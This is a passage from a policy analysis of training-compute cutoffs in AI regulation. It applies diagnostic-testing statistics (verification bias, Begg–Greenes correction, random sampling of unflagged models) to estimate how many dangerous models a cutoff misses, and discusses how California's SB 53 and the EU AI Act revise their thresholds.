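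If an obligation cutoff belonged at 10^26 FLOP and the odds of danger fell in proportion to compute, the floor would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the odds fell in proportion to the square root of compute, the floor would be about 10^23 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a $50,000 benchmark would add about 2% to the computing cost of a training run at the higher floor and about 70% at the lower one. The regulator should therefore pay for the benchmark, or use a cheaper one, for developers near 10^23 FLOP.

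A compute cutoff does not exempt every small company. The venture capital firm a16z, which has a financial interest in AI startups, points out in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that small teams can build costly models. It argues that many proposed thresholds fail to exempt these teams, and it prefers thresholds based on revenue. Revenue is a better guide to who can afford an evaluation, but a company with no revenue can still train a dangerous model. It makes more sense to use revenue to decide who pays for the evaluation, and compute and benchmarks to decide which models need one.

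Lifland and colleagues would ideally have outside assessors enforce a maximum level of risk, rather than only test capabilities. They acknowledge that this would take more preparation, and that judging risk is subjective, which would leave the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. A capability definition that officials can rewrite raises the same concern to a lesser degree. A published compute figure gives officials less discretion over whom to examine.

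The floor also has to stay below the compute needed to train a dangerous model. A commenter in backslashN's forum thread guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that newer methods could produce an equally strong model with about 10^26. If so, a floor of 3 × 10^24 would include such a model today. But if the compute needed keeps falling tenfold a year, then in about 18 months developers could train one below the floor.

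## Measuring the misses and revising the cutoff

A regulator that never evaluates models below its compute cutoff can't tell how many of those models are dangerous. In the example with 400 models, the higher cutoff flags 29, and evaluators find 8 dangerous ones among them. The cutoff's sensitivity, calculated from the regulator's records, would be 8 out of 8, or 100%, although the true figure is 50%.

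### Verification bias

Statisticians call this error verification bias. It arises when people who are positive on a first test are more likely to get the definitive test than people who are negative. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose result is above a set level, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

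Checking a few of the negatives reveals some misses but doesn't remove the bias. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) describes an imaginary study of 1,000 people in which a screening test finds 80 of the 100 who have a disease. If researchers verify every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones, they discover just 2 of the 20 missed cases, and the test's sensitivity appears to be 98% instead of 80%. In a real study of 487 hospital patients with chest pain, doctors verified 62.5% of the positive results on a heart scan and 6.9% of the negative ones. The scan's apparent sensitivity was 74%, and the corrected figure was 24%.

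The correction comes from Colin Begg and Robert Greenes, who published it in 1983. It uses the verified cases in each group to estimate how many people in the whole group have the disease. For a compute cutoff,

estimated sensitivity = (F × a) / (F × a + U × b),

where F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged models, a is the share of tested flagged models that are dangerous, and b is the same share for tested unflagged models.

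A regulator therefore needs a count of unflagged models and test results for some of them. For the count, developers must report models well below the cutoff. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that the choice of which models to test must depend only on the first test's result. If evaluators picked unflagged models because of complaints, the estimate of b would probably be too high.

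Without any tests below the cutoff, the regulator can only calculate a range for the cutoff's sensitivity, an approach Alonzo credits to Kosinski and Barnhart. If 10 flagged models are dangerous and between 0 and 371 unflagged models could be, the sensitivity is between 2.6% and 100%.

### Testing a random sample

Suppose the regulator picks 37 of the 371 unflagged models at random and evaluates them. Since 10 of the 371 are dangerous, the sample will contain one dangerous model on average. The table shows what the formula gives for each possible result, if evaluators make no mistakes.

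| Dangerous models in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated sensitivity of the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 39% | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 33% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 30 or more | 25% or less |

A single model can change the estimate from 100% to 50%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published research. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

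If all 37 sampled models are harmless, the regulator shouldn't report a sensitivity of 100%. When a share p of the unflagged models is dangerous, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all harmless is about (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). For n = 37, that value of p is about 8%, so even if the sample contains no dangerous models, there could be about 30 below the cutoff, which would make the sensitivity 25%.

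A regulator that wanted a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10 would have to test about 95 models, more than three times as many as the cutoff flags. Pooling three yearly samples of 37 would lower the rule-of-three limit to about 2.7%, but the oldest results might be out of date by then.

Evaluators also make mistakes, and false positives distort this estimate the most. If the evaluation clears 95% of harmless models, a sample of 37 will produce about two false positives and fewer than one true positive. A regulator should therefore re-examine each sampled model that fails, because counting every failed model as dangerous would put the cutoff's sensitivity at about 26% instead of 50%. False negatives matter less for this estimate. If evaluators miss a fifth of the dangerous models on both sides of the cutoff, the errors cancel out in the formula.

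The sample also has to be drawn at random from the whole period. *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* reports on a study that followed all 85 participants who screened as at risk, but only the first 92 of the 205 who screened as low-risk. That saved effort and may have done no harm, but with AI models, testing only the first 37 of the year would leave out the later ones, which are likely to be more capable.

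### Favouring the likeliest misses

An unflagged model is more likely to be dangerous if it used almost enough compute to be flagged, or if it scores well on benchmarks, which is direct evidence of ability. Evaluating models just below the cutoff also shows what the regulator would gain by lowering it a little.

Suppose 80 of the 371 unflagged models are near the cutoff or have strong scores, and 7 of the 10 dangerous models are among them. If the regulator tests 20 of these 80 and 17 of the other 291, its chance of finding no dangerous models falls from 34% to about 10%.

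The regulator then has to correct for having tested the two groups at different rates. Alonzo describes the usual method, inverse probability weighting, which divides each result by the researchers' chance of selecting that case. A dangerous model from the first group counts as 80/20, or 4 models, and one from the second counts as 291/17, or about 17. If evaluators find two dangerous models in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 8 misses and a sensitivity of 10/18, or 56%. Without the weights, finding 2 dangerous models among the 37 tested would imply 20 misses and a sensitivity of 33%.

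The gain in precision is modest. In this example, the typical error in the estimated number of misses falls from about 9 models to 8, because each model found in the second group still counts as 17. Testing fewer models there would make the estimate worse. Neglecting such a group is risky, since about half of the missed cancers in the Dutch bowel cancer data were in people with no measurable blood in their stool.

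A regulator that uses a benchmark to refer models for evaluation already has some results from below the cutoff, but it can't treat them as a random sample. In the earlier example, the benchmark referred 23 unflagged models, of which 5 were dangerous. Applying that rate to all 371 unflagged models would give an estimate of 81 misses. The regulator should count the 23 as a separate, fully tested group and draw its random sample from the other 348. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains how to extend Begg and Greenes's method to three screening tests in this way.

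### Incidents as a second source

Incidents can reveal dangerous models that no sample included, but they can also make the cutoff look more sensitive than it is. Models above the cutoff have more users and get more scrutiny, so suppose that investigators trace incidents to 30% of the dangerous models above it but only 10% of those below. With 10 dangerous models on each side, they would identify three above the cutoff and one below, and the cutoff's sensitivity would appear to be 75% instead of 50%. Correcting this with weights would require the two percentages, which nobody knows.

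Incidents are more useful for setting an upper limit on sensitivity. If 10 flagged models are dangerous and incidents reveal two dangerous unflagged ones, sensitivity is at most 10/12, or 83%.

From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The information must be anonymised and aggregated, so the summary will help to count misses only if the office sorts incidents by training compute and developers volunteer reports about smaller models. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but argue that the state still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

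### Which way the cutoff should move

Better training methods are the main reason to lower a cutoff. Heim and Koessler point out that the cutoff needs to fall at most as fast as these methods improve. If software companies get better at repairing security flaws, for example, a model with the same hacking ability does less harm. Defences could improve enough to justify leaving the cutoff alone or raising it.

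They give two other reasons for raising the cutoff. Evaluators may learn that models just above it are harmless. More developers may also exceed it as computing gets cheaper, which would increase the burden on small firms and the regulator's workload. But cheaper computing doesn't make a model of a given size less dangerous, so a regulator that raises the cutoff for this reason is accepting more risk.

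The earlier condition for a screening cutoff lets us compare these arguments. With the invented dollar figures, evaluation was worthwhile where the odds of danger were above about 1 to 27. If better defences halved the expected harm from a missed model, the odds would have to exceed 1 to 13. If a longer queue doubled the cost of each evaluation, they would have to exceed 1 to 16. Better training methods don't change the required odds but raise the odds of danger at any given amount of compute.

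A law could also let the cutoff move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. That would put the cutoff at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP now, and at 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP if the largest training runs grew fivefold in a year. A relative cutoff makes sense only for a screen meant to find the most capable models.

### A procedure for revising it

For a fixed target condition, the regulator can compare the odds that models just below and just above the cutoff are dangerous with the odds at which evaluation is worthwhile (1 to 27 in the table).

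| What to track | How often | What should move the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Least training compute of any model confirmed as dangerous | At every new finding | If it is below the cutoff, test more models of that size, and lower the cutoff if they confirm the pattern |
| Least compute with which any model matches the benchmark scores of known dangerous models | Every three months | The same |
| Odds of danger just below the cutoff, from the weighted sample | Yearly | Lower it if the odds are above 1 to 27 |
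| Odds of danger just above the cutoff, from ordinary evaluations | Yearly | Raise it if the odds are clearly below 1 to 27 |
| Number of flagged models and waiting time | Monthly | Hire evaluators first, and raise it only temporarily if that fails |
| Expected harm from a missed model | Yearly | Recalculate the figure of 1 to 27 |

Raising the cutoff should require stronger evidence than lowering it. If failing to evaluate a dangerous model costs $40 million on average and evaluating a harmless one costs $1.5 million, evaluation is worthwhile when more than about 3.6% of models are dangerous (odds of 1 to 27). By the rule of three, evaluators would need about 84 clean results in a row from just above the cutoff to be fairly sure that the true share there is lower. If one model in a sample of 10 from just below the cutoff is dangerous, the true share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, but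 that is a good reason to test more models there immediately.

Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether a cutoff needs updating. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a cutoff that was right on the day of a review will be 1.8 times too high after three months and ten times too high after a year. A regulator that can revise its cutoff only once a year should therefore set it somewhat lower than the current evidence suggests.

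Frequent changes to the cutoff are a nuisance for developers, who plan large training runs months ahead. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on the report that preceded SB 53, recommends limiting uncertainty through predictable periodic reviews, specific update procedures and consistent timelines. It also recommends that a competent body with enough resources make the updates. A change matters less when the cutoff is used for screening, because it only adds or removes an evaluation. The regulator could review the figures every three months, announce any change on a fixed date, and apply it to models released a few months later.

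### California's recommendations and the Commission's power

California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition of "frontier model". Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the department must consider, including similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, input from outsiders, and the practical qualities of a definition, such as simplicity. The list doesn't include how many dangerous models the current cutoff misses. If Congress adopts its own definition, the department must follow it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

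The legislature has to pass a bill to act on a recommendation. According to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, the vetoed SB 1047 would have required another agency to update its definition each year by regulation, starting on the same date.

The need for a bill makes the process slow. The California Department of Technology considered only outside input that it received before June 1, 2026. The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosure both came later, although the department can still take them into account. The legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect the following January. If the legislature acted as quickly on the first report, a new cutoff would apply from January 2028. By Ho's best guess, the compute needed for a given capability would by then have fallen almost 40-fold since the deadline for input.

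The European Commission has more power to revise the cutoff, but the AI Act sets no date for a review. Article 51(3) says that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the cutoff when necessary. These are binding measures that don't need a new law, though the European Parliament or the Council can block one within three months, or six if they extend the period. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the cutoff and that it had not committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to exceed 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

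Article 51(3) is also unclear about which way the cutoff should move. It mentions better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the cutoff, but the aim is for the cutoff to "reflect the state of the art", which could mean raising it as the largest models grow. Heim and Koessler think the Act's definition refers to the frontier at any given time, so the cutoff would have to move with it. They also criticise the article for including hardware efficiency, which affects how many developers can afford a large model rather than how dangerous it is, and for leaving out new knowledge about risk and improvements in society's defences.

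A better arrangement would combine California's fixed dates with the Commission's power to change the cutoff. It would also need results from unflagged models, but neither law requires anyone to test a random sample of them. California may soon have more people who could do this work. The Governor has ordered agencies to speed up work on two new laws, one creating a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models and the other a register of AI auditors. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).
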